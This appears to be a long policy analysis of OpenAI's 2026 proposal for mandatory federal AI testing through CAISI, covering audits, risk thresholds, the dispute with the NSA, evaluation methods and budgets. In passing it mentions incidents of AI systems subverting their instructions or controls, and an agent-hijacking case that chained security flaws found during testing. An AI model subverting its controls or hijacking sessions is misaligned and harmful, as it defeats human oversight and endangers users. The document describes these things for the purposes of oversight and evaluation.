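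OpenAI also does not specify the interval between assessments. A yearly visit could miss a model that a company trained, used for six months and replaced. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests requiring developers to register a fingerprint of each new model with an auditor and use the model only for safety testing until a minimum period has passed, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. This rule would guarantee a minimum time for safety testing, whereas OpenAI's deadline sets a maximum. It would also slow the company's own research, which OpenAI's assessments would not.

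By September OpenAI was applying a stop of this kind to itself. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the company had introduced a mandatory "alignment-evaluation gate" for its Astra model. The gate checks whether the model pursues the goals its makers intend before it is used more widely inside the company. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (The Next Web, 2026) listed such gates among the things OpenAI wanted from Congress. However, Lehane describes the gate as one of the company's own safeguards and does not include it in his summary of what the law should require.

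### The yearly audit, and who pays for it

Large developers would also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they kept their rules. The auditor would not assess how dangerous their models are. For example, if a company promises that two executives will sign off before staff get a powerful new model, the auditor would look for the signatures, while a technical assessor would check whether the monitoring of that model works.

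Each developer would publish a safety framework, largely setting the rules for its own audit. The auditor would check that the developer had followed the framework and met the law's other requirements. Khan points out that such an audit does not establish whether the company's public reports are complete or whether it was right to withhold parts of them. A company could also pass by following an undemanding framework.

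The company under audit would choose and pay its auditor, giving the auditor a reason not to offend a client that could hire someone else the next year. Khan mentions the usual remedies of rotating auditors and having someone other than the company pick them. Brundage and colleagues would add compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They say an assessor that publishes harsh findings may also lose access to the company's next model, because companies let assessors in by choice. A legal duty to undergo audits would reduce that pressure, though a company could still replace an individual auditor.

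OpenAI's blueprint calls for common audit standards but contains none of these protections. The company moved some way toward them in September, when Lehane endorsed AB 1405, a California bill to set registration and independence requirements for AI auditors. Later that month he backed the audit provisions of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the company's first support for a federal audit mandate. OpenAI had already proposed federal audits in June, but it had not yet backed a federal bill to require them.

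There may not be enough auditors to hire. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that probably a few hundred people specialised in frontier AI safety evaluation, most of them in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. Ten months later, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, still listed the assessment system as something the state needed to strengthen. OpenAI addresses the shortage by asking Congress to let CAISI give grants to new assessment organisations, but these would need years to grow.

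Khan questions whether the country needs a private industry of assessors. Governments usually certify private assessors when there are too many products for officials to check themselves. With only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the work, without taking fees from the companies and close to the classified information that some tests require. Khan allows that the workload could grow as developers produce more versions and internal models, and he considers a mix of government and private assessors reasonable. However, government assessors would draw on the same staff whose shortage causes missed deadlines.

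### "Severe risk" and other missing definitions

Many of these duties depend on the term "severe risk". Companies would have to evaluate severe risks, the law would protect employees who report them, and liability would apply to severe harms. OpenAI names areas such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, meaning an AI system acting in ways its developers cannot correct or stop. But it sets no threshold for when a risk in those areas becomes severe. Khan argues that the law would be unenforceable without one, and points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure that still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

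Drafters can set numerical thresholds for how severe a harm must be. In the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a catastrophic risk involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Someone must still judge how likely the harm is and how much the model would contribute to it, and a developer and CAISI would probably disagree on those points.

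The plan also lacks a threshold for which companies the law would cover. Khan compares the testing and audit requirements to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it becomes good enough to compete with the leaders. The Next Web made a similar complaint in September, noting that large developers already do everything on OpenAI's list while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. Lehane had already said that the rules should apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. That would spare small companies, but it would also exempt a small developer with a dangerous model. Covering every model above a certain ability would close that gap, but startups that reached that level would again have to meet the requirements Khan criticizes.

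Measurement is even harder, because experts have not agreed on how to gauge recursive self-improvement or the risk of losing control. OpenAI concedes that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure recursive self-improvement and asks CAISI to develop them. In Khan's view, the blueprint cannot yet bind any company on its central concern, because a company cannot violate a limit that nobody knows how to measure.

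Khan is right that no agreed measure exists, but researchers have proposed some that could help build one. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) explain that the usual test scores fall short because most cover software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue, and because high scores may not translate into faster work. They propose also tracking a company's operations, including how researchers spend their time, what share of the research budget goes to equipment instead of people, how often staff let AI make important decisions, and how often an AI system subverts its instructions or controls. They recommend reading several measures together because no single one is enough.

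Governments could start collecting some of these figures before anyone agrees on a danger level. Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting, perhaps as industry-wide totals, of how companies divide their computing power and of incidents in which AI systems subvert controls. A law could require that reporting now and leave the harder question of how fast is too fast until officials have a few years of data. This would give policymakers the visibility that OpenAI says they need, but it would not yet limit what a company may do.

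The choice of measures would also decide who holds power under the law. Khan writes that "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). CAISI would officially write the measures, but it would work with the developers and depend on numbers they supplied. Khan does not want to shut the developers out, since they have most of the expertise, but suggests three safeguards, which are to publish the methods, have independent experts check them and leave the final wording to CAISI. Khan also wants Congress to settle these matters before it overrides state laws, so that companies do not spend years without either set of rules.

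### Mowshowitz on tests that come back "flashing red"

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and its risks, was more favourable. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he wrote that the document far exceeded his expectations and called a stronger CAISI "flat out necessary". He saw dangers in mandatory testing, but thought it hard to argue against if it had a time limit and did not by itself block a release. He expected it to help the leading developers, who would get expert evaluations with little delay.

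He then asked what would happen if the answer came back "flashing red". He thought that if the warning was strong enough, the president and the security agencies would step in whether or not a law authorised them to, and the major developers would act accordingly. The government's June request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 fits that view. The request involved approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

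If Mowshowitz is right, the lack of a formal veto matters less in an emergency than Khan fears, because someone would probably act. But the developer would then lose the certainty OpenAI wanted from the law. Although the blueprint protects a company when CAISI is late, it doesn't protect one from an urgent White House request, which comes with no published standard, time limit or route of appeal.

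Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the plan reasonable in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduced. He argued that having a civilian agency do mostly unclassified tests was the way to keep testing from turning into licensing. Ball now works at OpenAI, according to Singer and colleagues.

Despite his praise, Mowshowitz would accept federal rules replacing state ones only on conditions. He feared that Congress would water down state laws that were already weak, that the administration would enforce the result selectively or not at all, and that lawmakers would then consider the problem solved. He also wanted penalties strong enough to force compliance, and doubted that even billion-dollar fines would do that on their own. OpenAI asks for "enforceable consequences" but names no amount. The FRONTIER Act would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for each violation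 of its audit rules. A company that refused an audit for a year would owe at most $365 million for that violation, or less than 0.04% of the nearly $1 trillion at which investors were expected to value OpenAI.

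## The dispute over which agency should do the testing

OpenAI and the White House agreed in June 2026 that government testers should be able to examine the most capable models before release but should have no veto. The June order and the blueprint differ on five other points.

| | June order | Blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory, once CAISI has the capacity |
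| Lead agency | The NSA decides which models are covered; Treasury, War and Homeland Security design the review | CAISI, with help from national security agencies |
| Risks covered | Cyber abilities only | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, recursive self-improvement and loss of control |
| Secrecy | Classified tests and threshold | No general secrecy, but CAISI can use classified computers |
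| Publication of results | None required; agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers | The developer publishes the findings and its response |

The order gives the Commerce Department a small part. Officials must consult it on the design of the review, but the text the White House issued does not require the NSA director to consult it when deciding whether a model is covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order also does not settle who should do technical work such as building the benchmark. OpenAI could therefore still lobby on that question.

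### What OpenAI wanted changed

Chris Lehane told Politico on June 3 that OpenAI was pleased with the order but would try to persuade Trump to hand the evaluations to CAISI (Farrell, 2026, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*). He said that CAISI already had the "sophisticated testing" the job required, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both shared information with it and built a close relationship. The two companies' earlier agreements with NIST gave the government access to major new models before and after release. A different tester would have to rebuild that working knowledge. But the close relationship also gives outsiders a reason to want a second opinion, since companies prefer to be tested by an examiner they know.

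Lehane also complained that the classified benchmark might leave companies unsure how closely the NSA would look at their models. "When do you hit the capability threshold?" he asked. James Sanders, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote in the centre's line-by-line commentary on the order that a fixed threshold will cover more models as other developers catch up, while one that rises over time will cover only the most advanced. Because the process is classified, a developer cannot tell which approach the agencies have taken. Sanders's colleague Vivek Chilukuri added that the order does not say what happens if a company and the government disagree about whether a model is covered.

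OpenAI's plan sets no threshold either, but if Congress wrote one into law, it would at least be public, and companies could argue about it openly.

Altman's post saying that the order "gets the balance right" did not mention that OpenAI wanted to move the testing out of the NSA's hands. He wrote that the country should build the best models, make sure they are safe and get cyber tools to trusted defenders, which were the order's main aims. The post does not contradict Lehane's remarks, since a person can support those aims and still want a different agency in charge. The timing may explain the difference in tone. Officials had yet to fill in the order's details, which, according to Bloomberg's story in Claims Journal, gave OpenAI an opening to influence them. Lehane told reporters in Washington the same day that many of those details were unclear.

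### A science agency or an intelligence agency

Dean Ball thought it mattered a great deal which agency ran the tests, even if neither could block a release, because he saw civilian, mostly unclassified testing as the safeguard against licensing. In the comment Mowshowitz reproduced, he added that the order's classified process raised the risk of a permit system in practice.

Ball did not spell out the steps, but an example can illustrate them. Suppose a developer gives the NSA a model and an official replies, citing classified results, that it is not ready. The developer cannot compare the test with its own, ask an outside laboratory to repeat it, or explain to customers why it disagrees. If it releases the model anyway, it defies a security agency over evidence that nobody else can see. Most companies would wait until the official was satisfied, so they would in effect need permission to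 release a model. If CAISI ran the same test with published methods, the developer could repeat it, show that a faulty set-up had caused the failure, and release the model with its response published alongside the findings.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, raised a similar objection to the August framework. It argued that a hidden framework cannot help people work out whether a problem lies in the model or in how someone set it up, as an evaluation should.

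Ball's argument depends more on openness than on civilian control. The June directive that took two Anthropic models offline came from the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, but its results had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer. A civilian department can therefore stop a release as firmly as an intelligence agency can, and an open test does not prevent officials from acting under a different law. But it does give others a public record against which to judge such a decision.

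Daniel Remler, also of the Center for a New American Security, thought that having an intelligence agency like the NSA do the testing might send the wrong message to allies considering American technology. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* raised the privacy problem of giving the government, including the NSA, early access to systems trained on enormous amounts of data about ordinary citizens.

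The case for the NSA is that it already has expertise and secure computers that CAISI would have to borrow. Its analysts track foreign hackers, so they are well placed to judge whether an attack written by a model is new or only repeats what hostile states can already do. Remler, who called it "a mystery" that CAISI was not in the lead, granted that the NSA has the technical capacity and expertise. The NSA also runs computers built to hold secrets, and the Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

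Some of the test material also has to stay secret. If a benchmark that includes unfixed software flaws leaked, attackers could exploit them, and a developer that saw the questions could train its model to do badly on them. These risks justify hiding the questions but not the results. Sanders said that evaluators often keep their questions secret and still routinely publish their methods and scores, for cyber risks as well as others.

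OpenAI conceded a good part of the NSA's case, since its plan relied on staff and threat data from national security agencies and on classified computers. Both sides expected intelligence officers to take part, but they differed over who would run the process and who would see the results.

The NSA's advantage also shrinks as the list of risks grows. It is a natural choice to lead a review of hacking ability, which is all the June order covers, but it has no obvious claim to lead on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or how fast AI is speeding up AI research. For the blueprint's wider list, an agency that can draw on several kinds of specialist makes more sense, provided those specialists actually take part.

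Britain involves both kinds of agency in testing. Its AI Security Institute leads the work and collaborates with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director. Transformer reported in July that some US lawmakers in talks within the House Science Committee had considered moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State department. They worried that the Commerce Department's main job, promoting economic growth, could conflict with safety. That objection also applies to OpenAI's plan if CAISI stays under the commerce secretary.

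### The halt to CAISI's reports

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo relayed the Journal's report in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government.

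The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It also reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

CAISI announced its new testing agreements in May but had to take the announcement down shortly afterward, a person familiar with the matter told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The White House was still working out its order at the time.

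The administration did not deny any of this. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told both the Journal and Axios that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success". A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to tell Axios why the order gave CAISI no role.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on June 26 about "reports" that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing (Budd, 2026). His footnote leads back to the Journal article, so the letter does not independently confirm the story, though it shows that a senator from the president's party took it seriously. Budd praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and asked the White House to let the two agencies work together, with CAISI publishing its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings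 help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, help American businesses avoid unsafe products.

CAISI has since resumed publishing some of its work. According to NIST's list, by the end of July it had posted assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the latter done with Britain's institute. It later added an assessment of GLM-5.3, which came out on August 14, and a draft guide to measuring how much a model improves a person's ability to carry out a task. ABC News was therefore too broad when it wrote in November that the agency "has stopped publishing its research." But the list includes no assessment of an American model since the reported halt.

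Even CAISI's assessments of Chinese models may have become narrower. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on August 13 about reports that the latest assessments no longer covered propaganda and censorship. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study those subjects and publish its findings "as appropriate". The assessments still covered security. In the one on Kimi K3, CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks.

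A report on the flaws of a Chinese model does not hurt American companies and may win them customers. OpenAI's blueprint, however, calls for public findings about American models, including the company's own, and NIST's list includes few of those even from before June. The nearest example is a joint pre-release test with Britain's institute, which dates from the period before June 2025 when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute.

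Under the blueprint, an instruction like the one in June would have less effect, because the developer would have to publish what it had learned even if an official silenced CAISI. That works only if the findings are unclassified, and OpenAI does not explain how a developer could publish results that came from classified computers and secret threat data. Unless Congress required an unclassified version of each report, the public might never see the most alarming findings.

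### CAISI's role since August

The Commerce Department had a larger role in the framework than the June order provided for. The order only required others to consult the department, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick led the work jointly with Cairncross and Bessent, according to an August report. CAISI "plays a role" in the testing, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), published on October 12. Because the framework is still secret, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI runs the tests or advises the people who do.

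According to NIST's website, CAISI's job is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that could threaten national security, and to coordinate with the intelligence agencies and others. On paper, then, CAISI does the unclassified testing and leaves the classified benchmark to the NSA. That is close to what Budd asked for, except that the results for American models are not published.

The agency has also come under closer White House control. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier, which would have been in April. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run the agency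 when he helped to stop its reports in June, and the halt was more a manager's order than interference from a rival office.

By November 8, CAISI had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House had removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge in April. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Khanna's letter describes Fall's departure as a resignation in one place and, citing press reports, as an ouster in another. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head.

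In October Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar", to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead in AI. The contrast OpenAI had drawn in June between a civilian tester and an intelligence agency was now less sharp. CAISI still belonged to the Commerce Department, but its staff answered to the president's advisers, and the head of the intelligence community coordinated AI policy.

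OpenAI's blueprint would deal with some of this by making CAISI permanent and setting out its powers in law. But it would have the White House coordinate the agency's staff and resources. It also includes no fixed term for the director and no limit on the president's power to remove one, so a president could still replace the director in four days.

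## What the Commerce Department can test, and what more money would buy

Altman was asking Congress to enlarge CAISI, an agency that no statute establishes. Joe Biden's administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it a new name and mission without a vote in Congress.

### From safety institute to standards center

Lutnick kept model testing as the institute's main activity but changed its mission. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has estimated the cost of the agency's work in detail, says the new mission focuses more on national security risks and foreign developments. CAISI also became the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy.

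NIST now says the agency's risk testing will focus on "demonstrable risks". OpenAI wants it to test for recursive self-improvement and loss of control, which are hard to demonstrate before they happen. NIST also expects the agency to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This gives the agency's officials some reason to be tactful about any faults they find in American models.

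In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI more work, including the study of Chinese models. IFP points out that the plan uses "should" rather than "shall", so it recommends these tasks without making them legally binding. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the agency in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, any commerce secretary can reorganise CAISI again.

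CAISI's first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The government later renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. Three more agreements in May 2026 brought the number of developers to five, not including Meta.

The agreements cover testing before and after release, joint research and information sharing, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They also allow tests on classified systems. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. By May 5 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST announced no minimum length of access, no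 deadline for handing over a model and no penalty for withdrawing, though the agreements may contain such terms that are not public.

### How an evaluation runs

Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a tester asks an ordinary version to break into a server and it refuses, the tester learns something about the safeguard but not whether the model could have broken in. With the safeguard off, the tester can measure the ability itself, which matters if someone later finds a way round the safeguard or steals the model. Testers then examine the safeguards on a version that has them.

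Cyber tests are the easiest to build because a computer can check the result. Many are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a program to reach a hidden piece of text. CAISI assembled one benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, from 285 difficult challenges on a training platform developed at Arizona State University. Another, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It records how far the model gets with each, from making the program crash to taking control of it.

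A harder test uses a cyber range, a simulated network of machines that the model must work through one step at a time. This is closer to a real attack because an early mistake can ruin the later steps.

The set-up can change the result as much as the questions do. To act, a model needs software that lets it run commands and read the output. Testers must also limit how much text it may process, measured in small units called tokens. If the limit is too low, a model may fail a task it could have finished with a higher one. When CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it gave every model the same software and the same limits, including one million weighted tokens per hacking task. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly.

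Equal treatment makes the comparison fair, but it may not show the most a model can do. IFP notes that evaluators need to experiment to find the set-up that produces a model's best performance. They also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a task by trying every possibility, or failed because the question was faulty. This experimenting and reading takes up much of the labour of an evaluation.

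CAISI combines the scores with a method from school examinations called item response theory. In the simplest version, which it used for DeepSeek V4, each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has an even chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI computes the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures, giving equal weight to each subject area, and converts the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 13, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. A single score is convenient for officials, but it can hide the fact that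 a model with ordinary overall ability is unusually good at one dangerous thing.

Biology and chemistry are harder to test because testers can't check a model's answers by making a weapon. They can ask it expert questions instead. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge a model's risk in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from the company's partnership with the agency, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But a model that does well on questions may still be little practical help to someone in a laboratory.

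Uplift studies address that problem by comparing how well people perform a task with the model and without it. They need volunteers, supervision and a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, so they take much longer than a benchmark. The agency is still working out how to do them well. It published a draft NIST guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on November 24, 2026, and is taking comments until February 22, 2027.

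After the tests, the developer gets the findings and can use them to improve the product. The best public example involves an OpenAI agent, a version of a model that operates a computer for its user. In 2025, the agency's researchers worked with OpenAI and found two security flaws that the company had not known about. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. Researchers then combined the flaws with a known method of hijacking agents and showed that a skilled attacker could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws.

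Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took part in the same kind of work with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it describes in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The OpenAI case is good evidence that outside testers can find flaws that a capable company has examined and dismissed. It is weaker evidence for the blueprint's idea that developers will act on advice they are free to ignore, because the account comes from OpenAI and because a software flaw that engineers can patch without delaying a launch is about the easiest finding for a company to accept.

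### DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's most detailed public evaluations of 2026 are of Chinese models that were already available, so they show how it tests models but not how it works with American developers before a model's release. It published its first long report on DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The follow-up on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026, covered nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

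DeepSeek's own figures suggested V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was released about eight months before V4. The choice of tests explains much of the difference.

| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
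| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles, mostly unseen | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language, unpublished | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges chosen by CAISI | 71% | 32% | 39 |

DeepSeek V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on the first three tests but fell far behind on two that CAISI knew to be free of leaked answers. One explanation is that public questions and their solutions end up in training data. But leaks cannot explain everything, because the hacking challenges came from an existing platform and produced the widest gap. The mathematics test was also too easy to separate the models, since both scored close to 100%. Whatever the cause, a buyer who relied on the developer's own figures would have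 overrated DeepSeek V4. CAISI had committed to its list of tests beforehand, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad.

The agency also found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across the seven. This comparison is useful to officials who follow competition with China, but it doesn't help determine whether a model is safe to release, and the same small staff had to do the work.

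The next assessment took longer. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI finished its 21-page report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), 22 days later. The agency judged it probably the most capable open model at its release. Overall, it was six months behind American models, about level with one from December 2025. In hacking, the area that worries the White House most, it was only about four months behind, about level with an American model from February 2026. CAISI called its safeguards and security mixed.

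CAISI and the British institute published a preliminary report on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, within a week. They tested only hacking and based the model's overall cyber score on a single benchmark, ExploitBench. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

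The two institutes also gave K3 ten attempts at a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

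These results are good enough to rank the models but too limited to show how dangerous K3 is. With one success in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. The cyber range also has no defenders watching for intruders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains an attack path that its designers meant to be found. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

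The testers said they chose a narrow set of tests because of how K3 was hosted. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so they could not run the model on their own machines. CAISI is in a similar position whenever an American developer keeps an unreleased model on its own servers.

None of the tests CAISI ran on DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3 measured how much the models could help with biological or chemical weapons. The agency may well run such tests on American models without publishing the results. It keeps most of its pre-release work private, regardless of the halt to publication reported in June. Outsiders can therefore judge its cyber testing fairly well but can hardly judge its testing for biological and chemical weapons.

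### A budget of $10 million or $15 million

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because some include a loan. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, with at most $10 million of it for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. CAISI also had $10 million to spend over 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money for computer projects. IFP counts half of that loan in 2026, for a total of about $15 million, close to the figure CNN reported the week of Altman's visit.

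The fiscal year and the loan period both ended on September 30. If Congress repeated the 2026 amount, CAISI would lose about a third of its money in the year Altman wanted it to grow. In November, ABC News put the allocation at $10 million a year.

The White House already supported more funding for CAISI in principle when Altman asked for it. NIST's June presentation, *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), shows the administration's 2027 request raising CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million. IFP puts the request at $27 million and notes that officials prepared it before Anthropic and OpenAI released the models that alarmed Washington in the spring. FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios told Obernolte at a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources".

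But the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and a House draft would cut them slightly further. IFP suggests that NIST could fund CAISI from the account that pays for those laboratories, since managers have discretion over much of it. That would be harder in a year when the account shrinks.

CAISI's British counterpart has a yearly budget of around $80 million, about eight times CAISI's $10 million, according to ABC News. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget. The dollar comparison is the better guide to what CAISI needs, because testing a model does not cost more in a country with a larger government.

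### What $100 million a year would buy

Khan interprets the House discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as setting a budget of roughly $100 million a year. The draft would authorise that amount for each of the fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*. Obernolte has said the agency probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it. The appropriations committees would still have to provide it each year and could provide less.

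IFP's cost figures allow a rough estimate of what the full sum would buy. IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, based on a salary of $195,200 (the top step of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025) multiplied by 1.8 to cover NIST's other operating costs. It adds 10% to the total staff cost for further overheads, then adds 10% of the resulting sum for contracts and grants and 8% of that same sum for computing.

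Each dollar of staff costs therefore adds about 30 cents of other spending, because 1.1 × 1.18 is roughly 1.30. A budget of $100 million leaves about $77 million for staff, enough for 220 people. IFP expects six to ten technical employees for each support worker, so about 190 to 200 of them would be specialists. The other rows below use the same calculation.

| Yearly budget | Staff | Of whom specialists |
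|---|---|---|
| $10 million (2026 appropriation) | 22 | 19–20 |
| $15 million (with the loan) | 33 | 28–30 |
| $28 million (2027 request) | 62 | 53–56 |
| $84 million (IFP's estimate for all tasks in the Action Plan) | 185 | 158–168 |
| $100 million (House draft) | 220 | 189–200 |

The second row's estimate of 33 people is close to the staff of roughly 30 that CNN reported. The last row probably overstates the headcount, because IFP applies one salary to everyone and says this understates the cost of senior technical staff. At $500,000 per person, $100 million would pay for about 154 people, of whom 132 to 140 would be specialists.

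The number of evaluations depends on how many of these specialists run tests and how thorough each test is. Excluding support staff and overheads, IFP assigns about 26% of its budget for a fully funded CAISI to monitoring the field and running evaluations. The rest goes to building tests, writing standards, recruiting experts and dealing with industry and foreign governments. At that share, about 50 of the specialists would run tests.

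If a full pre-release evaluation takes ten people 45 days, the length used in the earlier deadline example, five teams could work at once and complete eight evaluations each a year, or 40 in total. Developers would submit about 24 models a year at the pace Neil Chilson described, so the agency could keep up. If each evaluation needed 20 people, the agency could complete only about 20 a year and would fall behind again. Even with ten-person teams, if six models were submitted on the same day, the last evaluation would miss a 60-day deadline.

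By the same arithmetic, the present agency could complete about six evaluations a year. It actually completed more than 40 in the 20 months between its first agreements and May 2026, or about two a month. It must have assigned a much larger share of its staff to testing than IFP recommends or run much smaller tests than those assumed here, and it probably did both. The report on Kimi K3 shows how quickly testers can produce something useful when they test for only one kind of risk.

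So a shortage of money has not stopped CAISI from testing about as many models as developers release. More money would mainly pay for longer tests and more attempts at each task. It would also pay for serious work on biology and recursive self-improvement, where the agency has published the least. That is a decent argument for Altman's request, but it differs from the suggestion that the agency has no time to look at new models.

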